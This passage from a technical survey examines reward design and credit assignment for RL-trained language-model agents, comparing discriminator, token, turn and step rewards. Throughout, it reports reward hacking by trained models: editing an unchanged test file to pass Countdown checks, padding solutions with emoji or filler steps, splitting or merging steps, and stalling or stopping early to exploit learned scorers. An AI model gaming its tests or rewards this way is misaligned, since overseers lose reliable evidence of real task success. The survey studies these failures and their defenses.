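Damani and colleagues first applied VARL to bug fixing, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. It raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. A learner trained on the tests alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program, although the prompt told it not to. Training only on the discriminator, which scores whole responses without reasoning, produced small, human-like edits but didn't improve accuracy. Training with RARO's critic, which does reason, improved accuracy,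 but on different tasks, so reasoning is only one possible explanation for the difference.

In a second experiment, the learner had to solve a Countdown puzzle and return two files, its solution and an unchanged test file. It could cheat by editing the test. The expert demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them included this cheat. Training on the test result alone led to cheating in over 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty for drifting from the SFT model. VARL cut the cheating rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

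Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty failed because it constrains tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole output. But a response's KL divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences, so the penalty constrains the whole output too, and it may have failed because it was too small. If the SFT model cheats 10% of the time, switching to cheating every time produces a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At the largest weight they tried, 0.01, that lowers the reward by 0.023, while passing adds 1. Even if the SFT model cheats only 1% of the time, the reward falls by 0.046. In the 10% case, a perfect discriminator comparing the SFT model with a learner that always cheats would give a cheating response D = 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, so multiplying the reward by D would remove 91% of it.

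Adding D to the test result instead of multiplying them worked about as well for bug fixing but much worse here. Under the sum, a cheating response that passes the tests with D = 0.09 earns 1.09, which is more than an honest failure could earn. Under the product it earns 0.09, far less than an honest solution that resembles the demonstrations.

### Length as a source shortcut

Response length is the most troublesome shortcut in these systems. In GAD, a learner trained against a frozen discriminator began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, the learner didn't exploit it this way in thousands of steps, though its answers still ended up longer than the expert's.

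Damani and colleagues had a similar problem with stories. A discriminator given the full text relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. They instead gave the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. Training became steadier, and the stories scored higher with the judge used as the checker. With the descriptions, VARL raised the share of stories preferred to human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

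VARL also stops updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest responses reaches 80%. This limits the discriminator's lead over the learner, and so how much it can gain from an easy shortcut. As in RARO, half of the discriminator's training examples of learner behavior come from a store that includes old responses.

Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, restricts the input much further by reducing each response to eight numbers: another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and length. A logistic classifier scores these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and the reward is log D. Anyone can inspect the weights, and a change in wording affects the reward only if it changes one of the eight numbers.

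Length was one of them, and with a frozen classifier the learner exploited it. The average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. In the classifier for adult users, the two terms for length alone would raise the log-odds by about 2.4 over that range, multiplying the odds by more than ten. The learner's responses came to score higher than the expert's almost every time. The researchers compared two remedies, starting from an SFT model. The table shows how often another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the result to the original model's response, in percent and excluding ties:

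| Features | Frozen classifier | Classifier refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Without length | 83.7 | 84.6 |

SFT alone scored 79.0. Refitting kept the average length near 648 tokens, but removing one feature gave nearly the same win rate without refitting. So a designer who knows the shortcut can remove it from the input, while refitting also offers some protection against shortcuts nobody has thought of.

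A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily more useful. PARED's classifiers ranked the expert's response above another model's in 83% of comparisons for adults and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 responses from that other model, the judge preferred the pick to a random alternative only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar. The two tasks also differ, since features that identify the expert may hardly vary among one model's responses.

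On math problems, RARO's critic is kept from judging answers by style mainly because they are short, and a bare expression such as 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) has almost no style. When the answer is a poem, the critic sees the full text, including all of its style.

### The cost in credit assignment

GAD, RARO and VARL all use GRPO with one score per response. In RARO, up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, including any wrong approaches the learner abandoned, therefore share a reward of 0, 0.6 or 1. That may do little harm in Countdown, where the task requires skill at trying combinations. In one RARO solution, the 20th expression was the first that worked.

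Scoring whole attempts requires more attempts as the number of separate decisions grows. If each turn contributes independently and equally to the score, the variance of the total is the variance of one turn's contribution multiplied by the number of turns. Estimating one turn's effect from the total as precisely as from a score for that turn alone would take about five times as many attempts for the five-turn purchase and 80 times as many for an 80-turn bug fix. SeqGAN's completions could divide the credit among steps, but a reasoning critic would have to judge each completion. Five completions after each of the shopping agent's 15 lines of reasoning would mean 75 extra attempts and 75 extra verdicts.

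The four recent systems therefore provide little evidence about long tool-using trajectories. Most of their tasks require a single response to a chat, math or writing prompt. Even the bug-fixing learner submits one program and can't run it and try again. In a tool-using task, the expert and the learner may see different pages, and a critic would have to check dozens of turns instead of one answer. Comparing only the outcomes, as RARO does in math, would keep the critic's input short. For the shopping agent, the critic would judge the completed order and ignore everything else the agent did on the site.

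## Token credit against turn credit in agent training

Whichever unit a discriminator scores, the trainer must still decide how to assign credit to individual tokens. Several research groups have compared token credit with turn credit in agents that use tools or play games. Their agents learn from outcomes, such as whether a purchase matched the request, rather than from a discriminator trained to tell an expert from the learner, so only some of their findings apply to discriminators.

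### iStar: turn rewards from successes and failures

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, introduced iStar, which trains a PRM alongside the agent without labels for individual turns. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and a checker marks the successes. The PRM is a second language model, usually a copy of the agent at the start. It trains on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, using the same DPO loss that StepAgent applies to single actions. The reward for turn t is then

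$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where π_φ is the PRM, π_old is the agent before its latest update, and β is 0.05. A turn gets a positive reward if the PRM considers it more likely than the agent did.

The loss compares the sum of these rewards over one attempt with the sum over the other. The PRM is therefore a trajectory classifier, with the learner's successes and failures as its two classes. As in rePIRL, the labels constrain only the totals, but iStar's PRM is more limited in how it can divide them up because its probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. If the agent had a 99% chance of writing a certain token, that token's log ratio can't exceed about 0.01. Large positive rewards are possible only where the agent might well have written something else, while penalties have no such limit.

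iStar computes a turn's advantage by normalizing the turn rewards across all the attempts at a task, then adding the attempt's normalized outcome. The five turns of the shopping attempt had normalized scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1.0, −0.2 and 0.2. If that attempt was one of three failures in a group of four, its outcome advantage is −0.58, so the turns get −0.08, −0.08, −1.58, −0.78 and −0.38. The third turn, with the wrong size, gets most of the penalty, and the two turns before it get almost none.

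Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. These are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Outcomes only (RLOO) | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

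GiGPO also gives each turn its own advantage by comparing actions that different attempts took from identical states. On WebShop, iStar beats GiGPO by less than the variation between runs, but it beats outcome training by 9 points.

In the third environment, SOTOPIA, the agent negotiates with or persuades another model, and GPT-4o scores the agent from 0 to 10 on how well it met its goal. In the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama model from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% that Liu and colleagues report.

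### The same rewards, token by token

Cui and colleagues published PRIME, the token-level forerunner of iStar, in February 2025. As Liu and colleagues describe it, PRIME gives each token a reward of β log(π_φ/π_ref), where π_φ is the process reward model and π_ref is a reference model. The process reward model learns from a cross-entropy loss on whether the whole response was right, so it works only with yes-or-no outcomes. PRIME scored 5 points below iStar on WebShop, but the two methods differ in their loss as well as their unit of credit.

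An ablation of iStar comes closer to isolating the unit. Liu and colleagues kept the rest of the method and computed the learned rewards for tokens instead of turns. These success rates come from a single training run each:

| Use of the learned rewards | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcomes only) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Added to the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Separate credit for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
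| Separate credit for each turn | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Turn credit beat token credit by 7.1 points on WebShop and 3.9 on VisualSokoban. But the iStar run in this table scored above iStar's three-run averages, and using those averages would cut the leads to 4.5 and 2.6 points. iStar's standard deviation across runs on WebShop was 2.8 points. So turn credit probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

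Liu and colleagues blame the variance of token rewards. But a turn's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so both versions start from the same information. In the earlier two-word example, ordinary word choice gave the log ratio a standard deviation of 0.28 at a single token and 2.3 over a turn. Picking the wrong size lowered the log ratio by 2.08. If the PRM put that whole penalty on the word that names the size, the mistake would be much easier to detect from a token's log ratio than from a turn's.

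Token credit should then have outperformed turn credit. It loses its advantage if the PRM puts the penalty in slightly the wrong place, such as on the closing bracket of the tool call. Token credit would then discourage the bracket, while the turn's total would stay the same. The ablation may therefore mean that the PRM identifies the faulty turn but not the faulty token. This would be unsurprising in VisualSokoban, where the PRM is a text-only model and presumably scores moves from the agent's written reasoning, without the picture of the board.

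### A value for every token

In July 2026, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reported the opposite ranking. Their method, SAO, trains on one attempt per task, so a finished attempt doesn't have to wait for the rest of its group. With no group to supply a baseline, SAO relies on a value network that predicts the final reward from each prefix. It computes advantages from the changes in that prediction:

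$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the predicted chance of buying the right jacket drops from 0.7 to 0.4 when the agent writes "large." At that token, δ is −0.3, ignoring discounting. The parameter λ determines how much of a later change also counts toward earlier tokens. SAO skips the environment's replies by linking the last token of each turn to the first token of the next.

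Hou and colleagues compared this with two versions that compute one value and one advantage per turn. The first uses the value network's prediction at the turn's last token, and the second averages its predictions over the turn. The agent was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that solved contest math problems with the help of Python. These are accuracies after 400 training steps:

| Value estimate | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
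|---|---|---|
| Every token | 89.8 | 66.8 |
| Last token of the turn | 87.3 | 62.8 |
| Average over the turn | 85.8 | 60.5 |

AIME scores come from 16 attempts at each of 30 problems and can have a sampling error of up to 1.4 points each, so the 2.5-point lead could be due to chance. The ranking is the same on both benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A flaw in the turn versions makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the printed formula, a turn's δ is the next turn's value minus its own. But the prediction at a turn's last token already reflects the turn's mistakes. If the wrong size in turn three lowers the prediction from 0.7 to 0.4, turn three's δ is zero and turn two gets the −0.3. If the predictions within each turn are averaged instead, and the drop comes halfway through turn three, turns two and three get −0.15 each. If the code follows the formula, these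 versions credit the wrong turns, and a turn version that used the prediction from just before each turn might do better. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the last-token version misplaces more of the credit than the averaging version and still beat it.

The quality of the baseline mattered more than the unit of credit. After full training, SAO reached 97.3% on AIME 2025, and GRPO with the same clipping rule reached 93.5%. A single-attempt version gave the whole attempt one advantage, as GRPO does, but used a running average of recent rewards as its baseline. It reached only 79.8%.

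### Why both results can be right

iStar has no value network, and its ablation varies how the trainer groups a learned reward. SAO has no learned reward for intermediate steps, and its ablation varies how the trainer estimates the value of a prefix. A trainer could follow both results by scoring whole turns, placing each score at the turn's last token, and letting a value network give every token its own baseline.

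Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar arrangement, with rewards from the environment instead of a PRM. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on puzzles, navigation and robot tasks, with limits of three to seven turns. PPO with a value for each token succeeded 81% of the time on average, and PPO with a value for each turn succeeded 47% of the time. Three of the robot tasks account for nearly all of the difference, because the turn version never succeeded on them and the token version almost always did. On the other seven tests, the token version averaged 73% and the turn version 68%.

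The paper's own method, HyGAE, uses a weighted average of token and turn advantages and succeeded 91% of the time. On Sokoban, equal weights gave 83%, compared with 59% for token advantages alone and 38% for turn advantages alone. But the results vary widely. On the robot tasks, giving turn advantages a quarter of the weight lowered success from 98% to 73%, while half the weight raised it to 100%. Token-level PPO on Sokoban had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs.

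Turn length may matter too. Liu and colleagues capped a WebShop turn at 512 tokens, which is enough for some reasoning and one click. Hou and colleagues allowed attempts of up to 128,000 tokens, where a single turn can contain a long chain of correct and incorrect reasoning. Sharing one advantage across such a turn loses more information than sharing it across a short one.

### A larger bound and a larger variance

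Zhang and colleagues also prove that token and turn advantages give the same expected policy gradient if they are exact and the discounts match. The choice between them then matters only because trainers have to estimate them. For estimates based on a value network, they derive the upper bounds

$$\text{Var}(\hat A_{\text{turn}}) \le \left(\frac{1-\gamma^{I}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{I}\lambda)}\right)^{2}\sigma^2, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat A_{\text{token}}) \le \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}\right)^{2}\sigma^2,$$

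where I is the number of tokens in the longest turn and σ² is the largest variance of δ at any token. The turn bound is always larger. With 72-token turns, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, it is 32 times as large. The bounds on bias go the other way, at 1.04 times the value network's largest error for turns and 1.83 times for tokens.

A larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger variance, because the actual variance can be anywhere below the bound. The turn bound comes from adding the δs within a turn as if their errors all had the same sign. If the δs were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the turn advantage in this example would have 5.6 times the variance of the token advantage, not 32 times. A perfect value network would make them uncorrelated.

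The turn advantage can even be slightly less noisy than the token advantage, despite its much larger bound. Suppose the outcome is already certain and the only noise is an independent error in each of the value network's predictions. When the trainer adds up the δs of a turn, every prediction inside the turn appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its error cancels. In a long attempt, the turn advantage then has 1.001 times the variance of a single prediction, and the token advantage has 1.021 times. Real value networks are probably somewhere between these two cases, since their errors at neighboring tokens are neither independent nor identical.

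The proof also uses the same λ for both estimators, although one applies it once per turn and the other once per token. At λ = 0.95, a change one turn later keeps 95% of its weight in the turn version but only about 2% in the token version, before any discounting by γ. Part of the turn version's extra variance therefore comes from giving more weight to later changes. The two bounds converge as λ approaches 1. Hou and colleagues' formula would set λ to 0.998 for a 360-token attempt, which makes the turn bound only 1.4 times the token bound.

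The theorem is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' complaint about noisy token rewards, because they were describing noise in a learned reward and the theorem is about noise in a value network's advantage estimates.

### How few of the tokens are actions

In the shopping example, tool calls make up a sixth of what the agent writes. For real agents, the share is often smaller. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, counted the tokens of untrained Qwen2.5 agents in four environments. Action tokens made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the output overall, and 7.3% to 10.8% on WebShop. If every token has equal weight, most of the weight in the update falls on reasoning tokens.

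He et al. argue that the useful training signal is in the actions. For each Sokoban puzzle, they measured how much the reward varied between attempts and compared this with the average "energy" of the tokens, −log Σ exp(logit), computed by a frozen copy of the model. The rank correlation was 0.54 for action tokens and about zero for reasoning tokens. They treat energy as a measure of uncertainty, but it is −V in the inverse Q-learning view of SFT and can change without changing any probability. The correlation also doesn't show which tokens decide a puzzle's outcome, only which puzzles have uncertain outcomes. An agent can make the deciding mistake in its reasoning, before it writes the action.

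ActFocus scales down the weight of reasoning tokens and raises the weight of high-energy action tokens. With PPO, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct WebShop purchases from 22.7% to 36.7%. Without the energy term, the share reached 29.7%, so reducing the weight of reasoning tokens probably accounts for about half of the gain.

On WebShop, multiplying the weight of reasoning tokens by 0.3 worked best. Training eventually collapsed when the factor was zero, which removes reasoning from the update altogether. At 0.3, without the energy term, reasoning tokens still carry about 79% of the total weight. Agents evidently need some credit for their reasoning, at least where they have to compare products and rephrase searches.

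### Letting the text set the unit

Tokens and turns are both fixed units, but a mistake may cover only part of a turn. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses segments whose boundaries depend on the text. After an attempt, the same model computes each token's probability with and without the reference solution in its input. A token diverges if it is much less likely with the solution. A large divergence starts a segment, which ends when the model's uncertainty about the next token rises to more than 1.5 times its level at the start of the segment. All the tokens in a segment share the divergence of its first token, and tokens outside segments keep their own.

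GEAR uses these divergences to adjust the GRPO advantage. In a successful attempt, divergent text gets less credit, and in a failed one it gets more blame. The multipliers range only from 0.9 to 1.1, so no token's advantage changes by more than 10%. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model improved noticeably on math problems that it solved with a Python tool:

| Unit of credit | Accuracy on the test problems (%) |
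|---|---|
| Whole attempt (GRPO) | 67.6 |
| Token | 68.3 |
| Segment between tool calls | 68.2 |
| Adaptive segment | 73.9 |

Token credit and tool-call credit performed about equally here, and neither did much better than GRPO. The tool-call version is a weak test of turn credit, though, because it takes each segment's weight from the first token, which may have nothing to do with the tool call. The adaptive version is sensitive to its settings. Raising the uncertainty threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 lowered accuracy to 69.3%, which removed most of the gain.

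The divergence resembles the log ratio between learner and expert, with a model that has seen the answer as the expert. It has a similar weakness. The tokens with high divergence were mostly words such as "So," "But" and "Therefore." Li and colleagues interpret these as turning points in the reasoning, but the high divergence may just mean that a model that knows the solution connects its sentences differently.

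### Carrying the results over to discriminators

iStar would need only a small change to become a form of adversarial imitation. If expert trajectories replaced the successful attempts in each pair, its PRM would be a trajectory discriminator that also supplies a log ratio for every turn. Like AIRL-S with a real expert, it could then learn from tasks that the learner always fails.

Turn credit might no longer outperform token credit if one class came from an expert. In iStar, both classes come from the same learner, so writing style is a poor guide to the label. With an expert in one class, summing the log ratios over a turn would also add up the cues that reveal who wrote it. The iStar ablation also doesn't test whether a discriminator learns better from turns than from trajectories, because its PRM learns from whole trajectories whichever unit receives the credit.

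Hou and colleagues' result is easier to transfer, since a value network can predict a discriminator's score as well as a checker's. But the discriminator keeps changing, which makes its score harder to predict. Even with a fixed reward, updating the value network once per policy update instead of twice lowered SAO's accuracy on BeyondAIME from 74.8% to 69.8%. In a separate writing experiment, Hou and colleagues twice changed the rewarded style during training, and SAO adapted faster than a version with a running-average baseline. Adversarial training changes the reward much more often, though usually in smaller steps.

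The small share of action tokens also matters for discriminators. On He and colleagues' WebShop data, a token discriminator would get about nine-tenths of its training examples from reasoning, and a turn discriminator's input would be mostly reasoning.

All of these experiments also include an outcome reward, which limits the damage from misplaced credit. An agent that learns only from a discriminator lacks this protection, so the accuracy of the individual scores matters more. According to Zhang, PRM and value network scores are only proxies for an action's effect until someone checks them against alternative actions from the same state. IPR's rollouts provide roughly this check, and researchers could use them to test a discriminator's turn scores in any environment they can restart.

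## How a policy exploits the number and kind of units

A learned reward can rise while the agent gets worse at its task, a problem called reward hacking. When every unit has its own reward, one way to hack it is to change how many units an attempt contains. A shopping agent can click back and forth between two product pages, or give up after one search. A model that reasons in steps can split one line into three. Whether this raises the learned reward depends on how the trainer turns D into a reward and how it combines the rewards.

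### Stalling and surrendering

Suppose a turn discriminator scores three shopping attempts, and the trainer adds up the rewards. In the first attempt, the agent buys the right jacket in six turns, each with D = 0.5. In the second, it wanders around the shop until it runs out of turns, taking 30 turns with D = 0.4 each. In the third, it gives up after one turn, with D = 0.2.

| Reward for each turn | Success | Stall | Surrender |
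|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 4.2 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| log D | −4.2 | −27.5 | −1.6 |
| Log-odds | 0 | −12.2 | −1.4 |

If the reward is −log(1 − D), every turn adds to the total, so stalling gets the highest total reward even though the discriminator scores each of its turns below those of the successful trajectory. If the reward is log D, every turn reduces the total, so surrendering scores highest. Of the three rewards, only the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), gives the successful trajectory the highest total.

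*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described this bias in robot control. In its smallest example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner that goes back from state 2 to state 1 before continuing to the goal should get a lower return. A perfect discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and zero for the step back. With a reward of −log(1 − D) and a discount of 0.99, the detour returns 2.44 and the expert's route 1.78. The detour returns more because the step back carries no penalty, and the learner then collects the reward for reaching state 2 again.

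A policy can learn part of a task from the sign of the reward alone, without demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so that −log(1 − D) gave a constant reward of 0.69 per step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, this reward trained a policy to about a third of the expert's performance, better than behavioral cloning. On a task where a robot arm should reach a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

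A constant reward would be a useful control for language agents too. In ALFWorld, where the agent can't give up early, a fixed penalty per turn already favors success. An adversarial method should outperform that penalty before we attribute its results to the discriminator.

### What the log-odds don't cure

The successful attempt ranks first by log-odds in the table because its turns scored 0.5. Early in training, a discriminator easily recognizes the learner, so even good turns score lower. If the six turns of the successful attempt each had D = 0.3, their log-odds would add up to −5.1, and surrendering would score higher, at −1.4. The two totals are equal when each of the six turns has D of about 0.44. Kostrikov and colleagues note that learners trained on log-odds commonly end their episodes early for this reason.

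The opposite problem arises if the learner finds a turn with D above 0.5 that it can repeat. At D = 0.6, each repetition adds 0.41, so 30 of them add 12.2. A discriminator that takes the whole history as input can learn that experts don't open the same page 30 times, but one that takes only the current page and action can't distinguish the first visit from the thirtieth.

Both problems arise because the trainer implicitly assigns a reward of zero to all the time after an episode ends. A policy can therefore gain by ending the episode early when the other rewards are negative, or by prolonging it when they are positive. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an artificial end state to the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and let the discriminator learn that state's reward.

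In the shopping example, the end state is one of seven recorded states for an expert that always takes six turns, and one of two for a learner that gives up after one turn. The log-odds of the end state are then log((1/7)/(1/2)) = −1.25, and the learner receives this penalty at every step after it stops. If the learner instead takes 30 turns to finish, the log-odds are log((1/7)/(1/31)) = +1.49, which rewards finishing. The correction therefore pushes the learner toward the expert's length, whether its attempts are too short or too long.

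With this change, the robot arm learned to imitate the human demonstrations. But the end state is the same however the episode ends, so an agent that buys the wrong jacket in six turns gets the same reward from that state as one that buys the right jacket. The discriminator has to detect the wrong purchase from the turns themselves.

### Sum, mean and minimum

Averaging the rewards removes the simplest incentive to stall or give up. In the three attempts above, both the mean and the minimum rank the success first under all three formulas, because D is constant within each attempt.

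The mean also has a weakness, because an agent can dilute a penalty by adding harmless turns. If a wrong size scores −2.08 and the other four turns score zero, the mean is −0.42. Five more harmless turns halve the penalty to −0.21, while the minimum stays at −2.08 however many the agent adds. The average token reward in rePIRL creates the same incentive to add harmless tokens.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum with the minimum for a PRM that scores reasoning steps in math. They had trained it on human judgments of whether each step was correct, so it is not a discriminator between expert and learner, but the arithmetic of combining scores is the same. Their rule gives step t the return

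$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w,\end{cases}$$

where r is the reward of a step, n is the number of steps and w is the worst one. Take the five shopping turns from earlier, with normalized scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1.0, −0.2 and 0.2. The minimum rule gives −1.0 to each of the first three turns and zero to the last two. It blames the turns that led up to the mistake in full and ignores everything after it, including any recovery.

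Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each reward by a weight that is much larger for low rewards. They give the example of a nine-step solution in which the first three steps plan and the other six carry out the plan, with errors. When rewards are summed, the first planning step gets an advantage of 2.54 and the seventh step gets −1.24. The update therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learns to plan without ever solving the problem. When the minimum is used instead, all nine advantages are negative, between −0.05 and −0.32.

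With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when a checker also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the average score on five math benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training was stable for over 200 steps, and the average score reached 49.3 with the PRM alone, about the same as the 48.3 from a checker on every problem.

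At step 270, the run that used only the PRM also began to exploit it. The model wrote "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step based only on the text so far, so it gave these harmless openings high scores whether or not anything followed. Under the minimum rule, stopping there is safe because further steps can lower the result but never raise it.

Noise strengthens this incentive. If every step's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the expected minimum of the errors is zero for one step, −1.27 for six and −2.04 for 30. Scoring solutions by their minimum step score therefore favors those with fewer steps, even when the solutions are equally good.

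No way of combining the scores will reveal that an attempt is unfinished if none of the scores reflects it. Suppose the shopping agent makes the expert's first search, with D = 0.5, and then stops. The sum, mean and minimum of its log-odds are all zero, the same as for the six-turn success. The decision to stop therefore has to be part of a scored unit, for example as a "finish" action or an end-of-text token.

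### Splitting, merging and padding steps

*TRACES* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to define a reasoning step, and lists line breaks, special tokens and a second model's judgment among the ways to separate steps. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) instructs the policy to tag its own steps, so the policy writes both the reasoning and the boundaries that determine how many rewards it gets.

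If each unit's score were an exact log ratio, the scores would add up to the same total however the policy divided the text, so it would gain nothing by dividing it differently. Correctness scores don't add up this way, because half of a correct step is usually just as correct as the whole. Scores from an imperfect discriminator may not either.

Suppose a scorer gives four steps 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Suppose also that a piece of a step scores the same as the whole step, and that a merged step scores the average of its parts. The policy can then change the result without changing the reasoning:

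| Change to the text | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.10 | −0.6 |
| Split each good step in two | 0.4 | 0.07 | −0.6 |
| Merge the two bad steps | 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.6 |
| Add four filler steps at 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.6 |
| Merge everything into one step | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1 |

The minimum is immune to the first three changes, but merging everything hides the bad steps among the good ones.

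All three tricks have appeared in training. *Break the Block* (2026) describes splitting in a model that marks the boundaries of its own reasoning blocks. Without a limit on the number of markers, the model inserted them in the middle of computations because more markers earned more reward.

Cheng and colleagues found that the model merged steps when they subtracted a baseline from the reward of every step. If two solutions both earn 0.6 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a three-step solution gets 0.3 and a nine-step one gets −0.3. The model learned to write one very long step, which left the process reward model (PRM) with no separate steps to score. Computing the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum length instead of the actual length avoided this.

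Padding solutions with extra steps did the most measurable damage. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the step scores from a process reward model (PRM). The model learned to keep adding short steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these steps low scores, but the scores were positive, so each step raised the total. In one response, the added steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each and the total return reached 146, while a correct answer earned a reward of only 5. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% to 11.2% within the first pass through the data, while training with only the reward for correct answers raised it to 30.6%.

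### A turn score that rose while success fell

Fixed turn boundaries don't entirely prevent reward hacking. Choudhury trained an AgentPRM reward model, which learns from task outcomes, on 10,000 of the policy's attempts at ALFWorld, then trained the policy against it. After 400 steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's average score on validation data kept rising.

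Online DPO compares two turns from the same history, so the learner gained nothing directly by taking more turns. It must have found turns that the PRM overrated. Choudhury attributes this to a policy eventually leaving the range of behavior on which the PRM was trained. A turn discriminator trained once and then frozen would presumably have the same problem, in addition to any source shortcuts it had learned.

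The decline was also hard to notice from the scores. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all of their scores kept rising. The problem was visible only in the success rate, which can't be measured without running the tasks.

### A stable discriminator with little to teach

*KlaskTron-IL* uses GAIL with a single frame of a peg-and-ball game as the unit of discrimination. Each frame contains the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, together with the players' actions. The learner played passively, hovering near the center, and steered its own peg into the goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for behavioral cloning. Yet the discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55% to 60%, which could be read as a sign that the learner had almost matched the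 expert, since guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

The researchers then took frames from the expert's games and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator always rated a frame as more expert-like when the two were closer. It had learned that experts stay near the ball, which is somewhat useful but isn't the goal of the game. Even over the whole range of distances, the log-odds varied by only 0.09, which moves D from 0.50 to 0.52.

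A reward for proximity also shows how a small unit can leave out the purpose of an action. A peg can be close to the ball because it is about to score or is following the ball around, and a single frame doesn't show what happens next. The researchers suggest giving the discriminator a history of observations.

The unit may not have caused the poor play, however. The discriminator may have relied on the learner's higher speed, the shortcut mentioned earlier. The learner used its maximum speed in almost every frame, which would normally make classification easy. But the discriminator's accuracy was below 60%, which suggests that it made little use of speed, possibly because the trainer froze it whenever it recognized more than 75% of the learner's frames. The researchers decline to treat the narrow range of scores as the cause.

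### Defenses for tokens and reasoning steps

When the unit is a token, the number of units is the length of the text. Each token is a time step that the learner can add or omit, like a step in robot control, so the learned end state of Kostrikov and colleagues carries over most directly. The discriminator would score the end-of-text token and everything that would have followed it. The evidence for this defense comes from simulated robots, though. In text, the right length varies from prompt to prompt, so the end state's score would have to depend on the prompt.

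For reasoning steps, there are more options and more evidence. Gao and colleagues tested two ways to make padding unprofitable. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain any. Their Delta rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Added up from any step onward, these differences cancel except for that step's own score, so later filler can't increase it. These are the accuracies on MATH:

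| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| With summed step scores | 11.2 |
| With Clip | 30.3 |
| With Delta | 30.7 |
| With both | 31.4 |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but using them together improved results by less than a point over rewarding correct answers alone. Clip is biased toward short solutions, so it has to be combined with the reward for correct answers, which offsets that bias. Two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length, did worse in tests on artificially padded solutions, where they could still give repetition a higher reward than the correct solution.

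*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step for how much it raises average accuracy over the previous step. Accuracy itself is never negative, so using it as the reward can't penalize a useless step. When the reward is the change in accuracy, filler gets no reward, but neither do most useful steps, because accuracy often changes only after several of them. The method therefore also considers accuracy a few steps ahead.

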